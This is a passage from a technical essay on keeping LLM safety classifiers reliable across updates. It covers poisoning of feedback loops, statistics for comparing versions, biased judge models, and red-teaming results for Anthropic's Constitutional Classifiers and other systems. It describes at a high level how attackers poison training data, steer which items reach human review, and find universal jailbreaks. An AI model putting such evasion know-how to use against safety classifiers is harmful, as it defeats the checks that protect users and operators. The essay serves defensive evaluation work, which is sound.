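The lack of answers to blocked requests is an example of the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Changes in the block rate are also hard to interpret, because a lower rate may mean that attackers have given up or that they have found a wording that works. Pal and colleagues therefore don't treat Uber's block rate as a measure of errors.

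Operators need to distinguish these effects from deliberate poisoning because the remedies can conflict. A surge of complaints about wrong blocks may come from a bad update, in which case the operator should probably loosen the classifier, or from attackers organising complaints to get it loosened. Bursztein advises checking whether feedback is genuine and combining it with other signals before acting on it.

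### What the defences cost

A closed loop looks for unusual requests because they may be new attacks, but many defences against poisoning discard unusual items. If these defences are too strict, they also prevent the classifier from learning to detect new attacks.

Removing duplicates takes little compute and stops an attacker from gaining influence by sending the same message repeatedly, but it does little against paraphrases. Looser matching catches more of them but also removes real variants of an attack, which the classifier could learn from. Repetition is also evidence that an attack is spreading, so an operator should keep a count of the copies even if it trains the classifier on only one.

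Recording where each training item came from makes the damage from poisoning easier to undo, though it doesn't prevent poisoning. If an account turns out to be malicious, the operator can remove everything it contributed, including variants that a model wrote from the account's messages. This requires keeping training data linked to accounts, which conflicts with the privacy limits on stored traffic.

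Bursztein recommends capping how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each additional example less weight. With a cap of one example per account, an attacker would need 2,000 accounts to supply 1% of a 200,000-example training set. That would stop many individuals, but not someone who controls a million hijacked accounts. Limits on each account's activity have also helped to create a black market in accounts. A cap can discard useful data too. If the first person to use a new attack sends 40 variants of it, a cap of five loses 35 of them.

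Human confirmation catches wrong labels, though it took Sangfor about two hours per threat. It is much less effective against correctly labelled examples that harm the classifier. The attack messages in the SpamBayes experiment really were spam, so a reviewer who labelled them all correctly would have helped the attack succeed.

Rebuilding the classifier from a clean base model, as SESG does in every round, removes any damage stored in the old weights but requires a full training run. If the poisoned items are still in the training set, the new version learns from them again, so the operator also has to find and remove them.

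Testing the effect of each item, as Nelson and colleagues did with spam, would take too long with a language model. At six hours per training run, testing 2,400 new items one at a time would take 600 days. An operator could instead divide the batch into ten parts and train ten versions, each without one part. On Sangfor's hardware this would take 60 hours, nearly four times as long as a full SESG round without reinforcement learning. This method would also miss any damage that the test set doesn't cover, as the spam defence missed the narrow attack.

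Other methods inspect or repair a model after training. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, these need a small set of clean data. When a classifier learns from production traffic, people would have to assemble and protect that set separately.

### Is Sangfor's loop hard to poison?

Ming and colleagues write that human confirmation keeps the initial examples clean and the loop "hard to poison". They give this as a reason for their design but don't report testing it.

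The design makes direct poisoning difficult because an attacker who floods the service with misleading messages can't add them directly to the training set. Production traffic enters training only through the examples that staff confirm, usually a few dozen, and models write the new training items.

A reviewer might still overlook something the confirmed examples share besides the harm. If they all mention the same product, for instance, the generating models may repeat its name in thousands of harmful items, and the classifier may learn to block the name. SESG's near-boundary harmless examples would reduce this risk only if they mentioned the product too.

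The bigger gap is that staff can confirm labels only for the cases that reach them. New kinds of harm reach them through customer reports or clusters of unfamiliar conversations. Attackers can influence the clusters without getting any wrong labels past a reviewer. They can keep their requests close to familiar topics, where the novelty score is low, or send unusual but unimportant requests that compete for reviewers' attention.

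A malware experiment suggests that the step that selects examples for human review should have its own defences. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked both a malware classifier and the drift detector that chose which programs analysts would inspect. In one dataset, the analysts could check 500 of 6,212 new programs. An attack succeeded only if the classifier classified the malicious program as harmless and the drift detector left it out of those 500. The researchers assumed that every training label was correct, so the attacker could not rely on mislabelled examples.

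Larger changes to a program generally made it easier to fool the classifier. Beyond a certain point, they also made one of the two drift detectors rate the program as less familiar, so fewer attacks succeeded overall. The other detector could rate some of these heavily altered programs as familiar. Adding more poisoned examples also sometimes reduced the attacker's success. The experiment shows that correct labels don't stop attackers from manipulating which items are selected for review, and that the choice of detector matters. It involved software rather than conversations, so it doesn't show how easily someone could manipulate Sangfor's search.

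Customer reports are harder to manipulate on a large scale because Sangfor knows which company sent them. Relying on customers makes the loop less automatic but probably harder to poison. Techniques that staff collect from public forums lack this protection, since attackers can post there too.

Sangfor could make the selection more robust by reserving part of its reviewers' time for randomly chosen conversations. Attackers can't avoid random selection by making their requests look familiar, though most of the conversations reviewed this way would be harmless. The company could also test its claim by having its own testers plant a new threat among many decoy clusters and measuring how long staff take to confirm it.

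## How can anyone show that a new version is safer?

A new version of a safety classifier often gets better at one kind of harm and worse at another, so whether it is safer depends on how much each kind matters. In this invented example, an operator compares two versions on a month of harmful requests:

| Kind of harm | Harmful requests | Old version's misses | New version's misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
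| Fraud | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Weapons | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 10,100 | 1,002 | 510 |

The new version lets through about half as many harmful requests overall, but five times as many about weapons. To compare the two changes, the operator can give each kind of harm a weight and calculate

weighted misses = Σ weight × number of misses.

With a weight of 1 for fraud and 100 for weapons, the old version scores 1,200 and the new one 1,500, so the update makes things worse. With a weight of 50 for weapons, the scores are 1,100 and 1,000, so the update is an improvement. The versions tie at a weight of 62.5. The operator may not need to choose an exact weight, which nobody could defend. If staff agree that a missed weapons request is at least several hundred times as bad as a missed fraud request, the old version is safer.

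For the gravest harms, an operator may require that no category gets worse. This is hard to test when there are many categories. Suppose a new version is exactly as good as the old one on 20 kinds of harm, and each comparison has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one category appears to get worse is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A stricter test for each category gives fewer false alarms but needs more examples to detect a real decline.

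A version can also look safer just because it blocks more, as Sangfor's first version did on role-play. Engineers therefore adjust the thresholds until the old and new versions have the same false-block rate, then compare their miss rates.

Two classifiers that block the same share of one collection of harmless requests may block different shares of another. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but in production one refused 0.073% of traffic and the other 0.038%. The two systems protected different models, which may explain part of the gap. Their linear probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than their other classifiers did, although all had the same refusal rate on WildChat. An operator that checked only the overall rate could make its classifier safer without noticing that it now blocked more harmless scientific requests.

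### How many examples does a test need?

Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* test items. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is an approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate.

Sangfor's smallest test set, on dangerous safety advice, has 128 harmful and 56 harmless items. Even a perfect score on it would not rule out a true miss rate of 2.3% and a false-block rate of about 5%. The largest set, on false territorial claims, has 2,034 harmful items, so a perfect score there would put the true miss rate below 0.15%. The final version's F1 scores on the two sets are nearly identical, at 99.2 and 99.1, but the second is much more reliable because it is based on far more items.

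The bound also assumes the items are independent. If the 128 harmful items were 32 attacks, each in four similar wordings, and the classifier always caught either all four or none, a perfect score would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 9%.

It takes far more items to tell two versions apart. If their miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and each version gets its own sample, the number of harmful items per version is roughly

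*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The operator needs about 2,300 harmful items per version, or 4,600 in all, to distinguish a miss rate of 2% from one of 1%.

The test needs fewer items if both versions are run on the same ones, because only the items on which they disagree affect the comparison. If the new version catches half of what the old one missed and makes no new mistakes, they disagree on 1% of the items, and about 800 items are enough. If the new version still halves the miss rate, but 0.2% of the items are ones that it misses and the old one caught, the test needs about 1,100. If the two versions' misses are unrelated, the test again needs about 2,300, but the operator has to label each item only once.

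False-block rates are so low that comparing them takes even larger samples. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from 0.05% requires about 47,000 harmless items per version if the samples are independent. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its first Constitutional Classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations) in a sample of 5,000, and that the increase was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out a real increase.

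### What F1 hides

A classifier's F1 score can stay nearly the same while its errors shift from misses to false blocks. On Sangfor's set of 128 harmful and 56 harmless items, the version from the fifth round scored 99.21, which is only possible with two misses and no false blocks. The version from the sixth round scored 99.22, which means either one miss and one false block, or two false blocks. The false-block rate on this set therefore rose from zero to either 1.8% or 3.6%.

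The same ambiguity affects release decisions. Under Sangfor's rule, a new version can lose up to five points of F1 on an earlier threat. Starting from two misses on this set, a new version could miss 14 of the 128 harmful items and still pass, raising the miss rate from 1.6% to 11%. It could also pass if it caught every harmful item but blocked 15 of the 56 harmless ones. Ming and colleagues give separate rates of missed and wrongly caught items for only two of the six threats, gambling and role-play. Reporting both error counts for every category would remove the ambiguity without extra labelling.

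### Estimating misses in production

The miss rate in production is unknown unless someone labels exchanges that the classifier let through. Most of these are harmless, so an operator can label a larger share of the suspicious ones and then correct for this by weighting each labelled exchange by the number it represents. If staff label one in 20 suspicious exchanges, each counts as 20.

Suppose a classifier lets through ten million exchanges, and a screen that takes little compute flags 20,000 of them as suspicious. Staff label a random 1,000 of these and find that 52, or 5.2%, are harmful. That suggests the classifier missed about 1,040 harmful exchanges among the 20,000, with a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points on the 5.2%.

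A judge model can make this estimate more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combined a small number of trusted labels with a large number of model predictions, without assuming that the predictions were accurate. The idea is to measure the model's errors on the items that people have labelled, and correct its results on the rest. In the notation that later work uses, the estimate is

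share of harmful items = *h* + *λ* × (*j* − *j*₀),

where *h* is the share that people labelled harmful in their sample, *j*₀ is the share that the judge labelled harmful in the same sample, and *j* is the judge's share in the much larger set. The original method corresponds to *λ* = 1.

In the example, the judge labels as harmful 6.0% of the staff's sample and 5.8% of all 20,000 suspicious exchanges. The estimate is 5.2% + (5.8% − 6.0%) = 5.0%, or 1,000 misses. If staff and judge disagree on 16 of the 1,000 sampled exchanges, the margin of error shrinks from 1.4 to about 0.85 percentage points. Staff would have to label about 2,600 exchanges instead of 1,000 to get the same precision from human labels alone.

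The original method can do worse than human labels alone if the judge is bad. If the judge wrongly flagged 72 of the 1,000 items and missed four, the margin would grow to 1.7 points. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing *λ* from the data, so that a poor judge gets little weight. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels such an estimate needs, and warns that treating predictions as human labels leads researchers to plan samples that are too small.

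Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a model's failure rate from a few human labels and many judge labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) includes tests based on prediction-powered inference among its methods for certifying that a model is safe. Both still need a representative human-labelled sample.

Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from the 9.98 million exchanges that didn't look suspicious. If staff label 2,000 of them and find nothing harmful, the best estimate of misses in this group is zero, but by the 3/*n* rule there could be up to 15,000. A single harmful exchange in the sample would add 4,990 to the estimate. If staff also review the blocked exchanges and estimate that 9,000 were harmful, the 1,000 misses estimated among the suspicious exchanges give a miss rate of 1,000 out of 10,000,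 or 10%. The true rate could be as high as 16,000 out of 25,000, or 64%. Lowering the limit for the unsuspicious group to 1,000 misses would require labelling about 30,000 of its exchanges, which would take 500 hours at a minute each. Weighted sampling therefore gives a precise estimate of the misses that the screen flags as suspicious, but only a loose upper limit on the rest.

### Correcting the judge

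Another method corrects the judge's results using its known error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the share of items a judge flags is biased unless the judge is perfect. The correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For a judge of harmful content, sensitivity is the share of harmful items it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless items it leaves alone. If the judge flags 1.2% of a sample, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the formula gives a true share of 0.22%. If the specificity is 98.9%, the answer is 0.11%, and at 98.8% it is zero. When harm is rare, as it is in the traffic safety classifiers screen, a small error in specificity can therefore greatly change the corrected estimate. To measure specificity to within a tenth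 of a percentage point, the operator would need human labels on about 38,000 harmless items.

Sensitivity is hard to measure for the opposite reason, because a random sample contains too few harmful items. A medical paper, *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), compared a judge model with clinicians on 120 answers. The judge called 44% of them unsafe, but a majority of clinicians did so for only eight (6.7%). The judge caught all eight, but with so few cases that result is compatible with missing up to 31% of unsafe answers. The researchers then assembled 72 more answers under conditions likely to produce unsafe advice, such as leaving out information the model needed. They did not use the judge's verdicts to select these answers, because that would have biased the estimate of how much the judge misses. Clinicians still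 found only about 9% of them unsafe.

### A judge that favours one version

When an operator compares two versions, the judge's errors cancel out if the judge is equally accurate for both. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which it isn't. A customer-service system improves from 63% to 65% correct answers. The judge recognises 90% of the old system's correct answers but only 87% of the new one's, and wrongly accepts 5% of the incorrect answers from either. It therefore rates the old system at 58.55% and the new one at 58.30%, so a real gain of two percentage points looks like a loss of a quarter of a point. Adding test items would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

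Correcting for the judge's errors can make a comparison between two versions less accurate if the operator measures those errors on one version and applies the correction to both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on two language models answering exam questions. One measure of a judge's quality is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. In one case, sharing the correction between models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before sharing any correction.

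In a closed loop, the judge is likely to favour the new version because the judge may have labelled that version's training data. Suppose the two versions disagree on 100 items and each is right on 50. If the judge correctly labels the 50 items the new version got right but repeats its mistakes on 20 of the others, the new version appears to win 70 to 30. People should therefore label at least a sample of the disagreements, without knowing which version gave which verdict.

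### Reusing the test set

A test set gets less reliable each time developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose a team trains 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and tests them on 128 harmful items. If their errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one version misses no more than two items, a measured miss rate of 1.6% or less. Releasing the version with the best score would improve the reported result without making anyone safer. Real versions share many errors, so the effect would be smaller, but it accumulates over many rounds of selection.

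In a mild example, Cunningham and colleagues combined two classifiers into one score and chose the weights that minimised successful attacks on the test set itself. Equal weights did nearly as well, so this probably had little effect on the reported result.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how large a test set must be to stay reliable when it is reused. Their system tests each new version automatically and tells the developers whether it passed. Estimating one version's accuracy to within a percentage point with 99.99% reliability requires about 46,000 labelled items. Testing 32 versions to the same standard requires 63,000 if the developers don't learn the results, and 157,000 if they do.

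The number rises so much because each result can influence the next version. After *H* tests there are 2ᴴ possible sequences of passes and failures, and the test set has to be reliable for all of them. If *ε* is the permitted error and *δ* the permitted risk of exceeding it, the number of items is

*n* = (*H* ln 2 − ln *δ*) / (2*ε*²).

With a new version every week, 32 versions would take about seven months. An operator can avoid much of the increase by replacing the test set whenever a version passes. While a test set is in use, the developers then learn only that versions have failed it, which tells them much less about its items. But in a closed loop, a successful round ends with a pass, so the operator would need a new test set for almost every release.

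Renggli and colleagues also reduce labelling by having people label only the items on which the old and new versions disagree. If the versions disagree on at most a tenth of the items, 2,188 labels per version are enough to compare their accuracy to within one point. At five seconds a label, this takes about three hours. Deciding whether an exchange about chemistry is harmful takes longer. At a minute a label, the work would take 36 hours, more than twice as long as a typical round at Sangfor.

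An error of one percentage point is also far too large for ordinary traffic. If 0.1% of exchanges are harmful, a classifier that blocks nothing is 99.9% accurate. The operator would have to run separate tests on harmful and harmless items and allow a much smaller error on the harmless ones.

### What a frozen test set leaves out

A frozen test set contains only threats known when it was assembled. It is good for finding regressions, but a classifier can keep a perfect score on it while missing more and more attacks in production.

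*A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) suggests turning the usual test around, by keeping one version of a model fixed and testing it on a series of new samples. Combining both tests separates changes in the classifier from changes in its traffic, as these invented miss rates illustrate:

| | Threats known in January | Threats known in June |
|---|---:|---:|
| January version | 2% | 6% |
| June version | 2% | 3% |

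Both versions miss 2% of attacks on the January test set. On the June set, the new version misses 3% and the old one would miss 6%, so the update was worthwhile. But attackers now get through more often than they did in January. Whether the new version is safer than the old one is therefore a separate question from whether the system is safer than before.

Even a fresh, well-labelled test may measure something that matters little in practice. Schultzberg checked how well a judge's ratings of 183 headline changes predicted the changes' effects on click rates. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the effects. This is unsurprising, because the judge rated how informative the headlines were, not how tempting. A safety classifier's test set would have a similar problem if it consisted mainly of attacks that the main model refuses anyway,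 because the classifier could catch many more of them without preventing any harm.

An operator can learn whether test results predict real improvements only from earlier updates for which it measured both. Once it starts releasing updates on test results alone, it stops collecting this evidence for them. Schultzberg therefore recommends choosing some of these updates at random for a full trial. A full trial can quickly compare how often the two versions wrongly block requests, but counting missed attacks still requires the costly labelling described above.

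### Constitutional Classifiers and human attackers

Testing a new version on stored attacks can't show how people will respond to it. Cunningham and colleagues note that no defence is perfectly robust, and that attackers typically find new ways past defences that used to work. Anthropic therefore pays people to try to break its Constitutional Classifiers before relying on them.

The name comes from the "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to write artificial requests and answers, then varies them by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples and a fixed set of harmless requests from a contractor.

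In tests of the first prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, despite a reward of up to $15,000. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built a version that refused fewer and tested it on 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, of which 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

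Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 was a harder test. Four participants answered all eight questions, the first after five days, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak. This is consistent with the earlier result, because under the 3/*n* rule, finding no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours is compatible with a rate of one per 1,000 hours, and the challenge produced one in about 3,700 hours. The 4.4% success rate on artificial attacks was precise, but it didn't measure how long a determined person would need to get past the classifiers.

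The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in production it could have responded to the attacks.

The second generation, Constitutional Classifiers++, appeared in January 2026. Its final system is the cascade that uses a linear probe as its screen. During training, engineers average the probe's scores over 16 tokens (words or parts of words) so that one odd word doesn't stop a harmless answer. When the probe passes an exchange on to the classifier, the system decides whether to block it using a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to share fewer mistakes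 than two separate classifiers do.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack this system and three earlier ones. They counted an attack as a serious break if it got a system to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Serious breaks | Attempts | Breaks per 100,000 attempts | Refusals in production |
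|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one serious break took 30 hours to find, and no attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Four attacks on the last-generation system and one on the exchange classifier had done so.

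These are strong results for a system that refuses so little traffic, but they don't show that each version was more robust than the one before. If the final system were only as robust as the previous generation, there would still be about a 15% chance of seeing at most one break in 198,000 attempts. If it were only as robust as the two-stage cascade, the chance would be about 50%. The tests also differed. The systems protected different models, and before testing the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks.

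Tests of the two-stage cascade show that an unsuccessful search can miss jailbreaks that exist. Paid participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside that programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper reports no universal jailbreak of the final system, which may mean that it is harder to break or that fewer experts had tried.

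How much refusals fell depends on which earlier system is the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, using the uncertain 0.38% from the sample of 5,000 conversations. The drop is about a third from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the last-generation system. The final system also refused more often than the two systems before it. Its main advantage over those two is that it needs less computing power, about an eighth of what the two-stage cascade needs.

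The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which the new system scored production traffic without blocking anything. Shadow deployments can safely estimate how many requests a version would refuse, but they can't show how attackers would adapt, because attackers never encounter the new version.

### Testing a version every week

Testing every weekly release for 1,736 hours would take 43 full-time testers, but a much shorter test could easily miss a serious decline in safety. Suppose that testers find one serious break per 1,736 hours on the current version, and that an update makes the classifier ten times easier to break. A 40-hour test of the new version would have only a 21% chance of finding a break. For a 95% chance, the testers would need about 520 hours.

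Thirteen weeks of 40-hour tests add up to 520 hours, so an operator could detect such a decline within a quarter if the weakness persisted from version to version. Assigning testers at random to the current version or an older one, without telling them which, would prevent the operator from mistaking more skilful testers for a weaker classifier.

Between human tests, an operator can replay attacks that people wrote earlier to check whether an update has reopened an old gap. This works only if the attacks weren't in the training data. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of training entirely, which also guards against near-copies of the test attacks in the training data. However, a replay tests the new version only against attacks designed for other versions.

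An operator can run automated attackers that adapt to each version of the classifier, and compare how many attempts they need to get past the old and new ones. But people find attacks that these programs miss. To check whether the automated score is a useful substitute for human testing, the operator would have to run the programs on past versions that people had also attacked, and see whether the two scores improved together. With only a handful of such versions, agreement could easily be a coincidence. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from their own experience that relying on artificial tests alone can lead developers to fit a classifier to a limited set of cases, and that regular human testing remains essential.

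If there isn't time for enough testing, an operator can run both versions and block whatever either of them would block. Every request the old version would stop is still stopped, so the miss rate can't rise, and the operator doesn't need attack data to show this. However, the false-block rate can't fall, so this approach can't fix a classifier that blocks too much. That rate may also rise with each version added. In the worst case, two versions that each block 0.05% of harmless requests, but never the same ones, together block 0.1%. Running both also uses more computing power. An operator could run both after an urgent update until a proper human test is done, then retire one.

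## When may an update go live without human approval?

If nobody approves an update before its release, automated tests have to catch whatever it breaks. Retraining nearly always breaks something, even when the new version makes fewer mistakes overall.

### Why a better classifier makes new mistakes

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, but they differed on 10.4% of them. If those differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would correct about 5.2% of the images and introduce new errors on another 5.2%.

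Researchers call each such new error a negative flip and each correction a positive flip. The average shows only the difference between them:

change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

Training searches for weights that keep the total penalty over all examples low. Many sets of weights do this about equally well, and ordinary training doesn't favour those that make the same mistakes as the old version. In Yan and colleagues' tests, starting from the old weights didn't prevent negative flips, where the new version gets wrong an item that the old one got right. Replacing an early classifier with a far more accurate one still caused them on 3% of images. They tended to occur on items the models were uncertain about, but an operator who checked only borderline cases would miss some.

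Since Sangfor's SESG trains every version afresh, some of its verdicts may change in each round for reasons unrelated to the new threat.

Negative flips also occur in malware detection, where an updated detector can miss a malicious app that the old one caught. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) updated detectors with three months of new apps at a time. With several standard methods, about 3% of malicious apps were negative flips after an update. With a simpler type of detector, the figure was about 6%.

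Attackers can exploit this forgetting. *MADAR* (2025) describes a "retrograde" attack on detectors that learn only from the newest data, in which attackers bring back old malware, or a slightly modified version, once the detector no longer catches it. Old jailbreaks stay online too, so attackers can easily retry them after each update.

An update can also weaken a classifier in a way that replaying stored attacks doesn't reveal. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) distinguishes ordinary negative flips from losses of robustness. When robustness is lost, the new version still recognises the original item but fails on an altered copy that the old version would have caught.

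### Three remedies

An operator can retrain on all past data, train on the new data plus a sample of the old, or penalise the new version during training for changing verdicts the old one got right. Ghiani and colleagues compared these methods on two collections of Android apps. "New misses" is the share of malware that the old version caught and the new one missed (negative flips), averaged over the updates.

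| Training method | New misses, 2017–19 apps | Recall, 2017–19 apps | New misses, 2014–18 apps | Recall, 2014–18 apps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Newest data only | 3.17% | 84.0% | 2.92% | 84.9% |
| With rehearsal | 2.76% | 83.2% | 2.28% | 85.7% |
| With a penalty | 1.05% | 83.7% | 1.75% | 81.3% |
| With rehearsal and a penalty | 1.00% | 81.9% | 1.33% | 81.4% |
| All past data | 1.16% | 87.1% | 0.54% | 92.3% |

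Retraining on all the data gave the best recall and few new misses. Antivirus companies can't easily do this, because the testing institute AV-TEST records about 450,000 new malicious samples a day. Full retraining is feasible for a safety classifier that gains a few thousand examples per threat, and SESG retrains on all the examples it has selected. But even full retraining produced new misses on about 1% of malware in one collection, so an operator still has to test for them.

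Rehearsal helped only a little here, probably because the detector kept just 200 old examples. Larger samples reduced regressions further. Rehearsal also requires keeping old examples, which may conflict with limits on storing users' conversations unless a model wrote the examples.

The penalty comes from Yan and colleagues. It adds a second term to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × Σ [*α* + *β* × *c*(*x*)] × ½‖*f*(*x*) − *f*₀(*x*)‖².

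*f*(*x*) and *f*₀(*x*) are the new and old models' raw outputs for item *x*, and *c*(*x*) is 1 if the old model classified the item correctly and 0 otherwise. The weight *α* keeps the new model close to the old one on every item, and *β* adds extra weight where the old model was right. On images, the penalty reduced negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Giving more weight to the examples the old model got right, without comparing the two models' outputs, barely helped.

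The penalty hurts performance more when the new model could improve a lot on the old one. In one test, where the new model was larger and had more training data, ordinary training lowered the error rate from about 35% to 24%. Training with the penalty lowered it only to 28%, though it reduced negative flips from 3.6% to 2.4%. The table shows a similar loss for the older Android apps, where the penalty prevented many new misses but lowered recall by more than three points. An operator who counted only new misses would have chosen the detector that let more malware through overall.

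This could be a serious problem for a safety classifier learning a new kind of harm. The *α* term pulls the new version towards the old version even where the old version was wrong, and on a new threat the old version may have been wrong most of the time. Neither study tested language models, so the size of the effect on safety classifiers is unknown.

Yan and colleagues also tried replacing each model with a group of 16 and averaging their outputs. Negative flips fell to 1.7% and accuracy improved, but running 16 models for every request would be too expensive for most services.

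### SIFT: release by automatic test

*A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIFT, a system from the software company FlowX.AI that sorts business documents and can release updates without human approval. A small classifier handles most pages and sends those it classifies with low confidence to a judge model. The judge's high-confidence verdicts become training data. A scheduler starts retraining when enough new examples accumulate, when the classifier reaches a certain age or when its average confidence shifts.

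The release gate lets an update go live automatically if it passes two checks and improves accuracy by the required amount. Otherwise, the update waits for human approval. The first check rejects any update that scores a lower F1 than the current version on any category the operator has listed as critical. The second scores the update on a frozen test set and rejects it if overall accuracy or the F1 score of a critical category falls.

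Răduță and colleagues tested the mechanism with a simplified version that sorted news articles into four topics, with business news as the critical category. The first classifier, trained on 1,200 articles, had an accuracy of 66.1% and an F1 score of 60.9 on business news. Its predictions were uncertain for 41% of another 800 articles, which a judge model then labelled. Retraining on those labels raised accuracy to 71.8% and the F1 score on business news to 69. The researchers got nearly the same result with a judge model from another company, and the gate accepted both updates.

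They then deliberately mislabelled 60% of the business articles in a third update's training data. The business score fell to 34.5, and the gate blocked the release.

This shows that the gate can reject a bad update, but a fall of 26 points would be obvious in almost any test. The experiment doesn't show whether the gate would catch a loss of one or two points, or poisoned examples that affect only requests with a rare feature. Răduță and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the check on critical categories, not how the frozen test set performs as the training data changes. They also left out human review and used a simpler classifier than the one in their product. They warn that the gate can't detect a regression on a kind of document missing from the frozen set, or an error that the judge and the frozen set share.

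A rule against any decline will also reject good updates. Suppose a new version is as good as the old one on five critical categories, and each measured score is equally likely to come out slightly higher or slightly lower. If the scores vary independently, only one such version in 32 would pass. Staff would have to review many harmless updates that the rule rejected, or the operator could keep retraining until a version passed by luck, which would make the test set less reliable.

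SIFT's task is also easier than a safety classifier's, because people who send in contracts don't usually rewrite them to get past the software that sorts them.

### Uber: a person approves every update

Uber never lets production signals change its guardrail's rules without an independent reviewer's approval. Pal and colleagues describe several measures that make it harder for a bad draft to reach the reviewer with good test results.

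The team divides the examples into a discovery pool and held-out validation pools. A program proposes new rules based on errors in the discovery pool. Its draft rules must meet fixed thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed on every held-out pool. The program can't change labels or approve its own draft, so it can't pass the test by relabelling its mistakes as correct.

Uber does not show the guardrail's verdict to the judge model that labels production examples. Seeing the verdict might bias the judge toward agreeing with it, which would hide the guardrail's errors.

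When a draft set of rules is ready for testing, Uber makes a copy that later edits to the draft don't change. This copy goes through testing, review and release, so the rules that go live are the ones the reviewer approved.

Human approval is particularly useful at Uber because the updates are written rules. A reviewer can read a new rule against "requests about other people's accounts" and realise that it would block a parent booking a ride for a child. Reviewers can't spot such mistakes by reading a classifier's 1.7 billion parameters. If they see only a retrained classifier's test scores, they have little more information than an automated gate uses, so the operator should also show them examples on which the old and new versions disagree.

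SESG combines an automatic rule with a release review, but Ming and colleagues don't describe what its reviewers check.

### Small losses that add up

The five F1 points that SESG lets a new version lose on an earlier threat can add up, because Ming and colleagues measure the loss against the version currently in production. Each release can therefore lower the standard for the next one. Suppose a classifier starts with an F1 score of 99 on gambling, and each of the next six releases loses the full five points. If the classifier blocks no harmless items in the gambling test, the F1 scores correspond to these miss rates:

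| Release | F1 on gambling | Miss rate | Passes the rule? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Start | 99 | 2% | – |
| 1 | 94 | 11% | Yes |
| 2 | 89 | 20% | Yes |
| 3 | 84 | 28% | Yes |
| 4 | 79 | 35% | Yes |
| 5 | 74 | 41% | Yes |
| 6 | 69 | 47% | Yes |

The classifier has lost 30 points and now misses nearly half of the gambling requests, yet every release passed.

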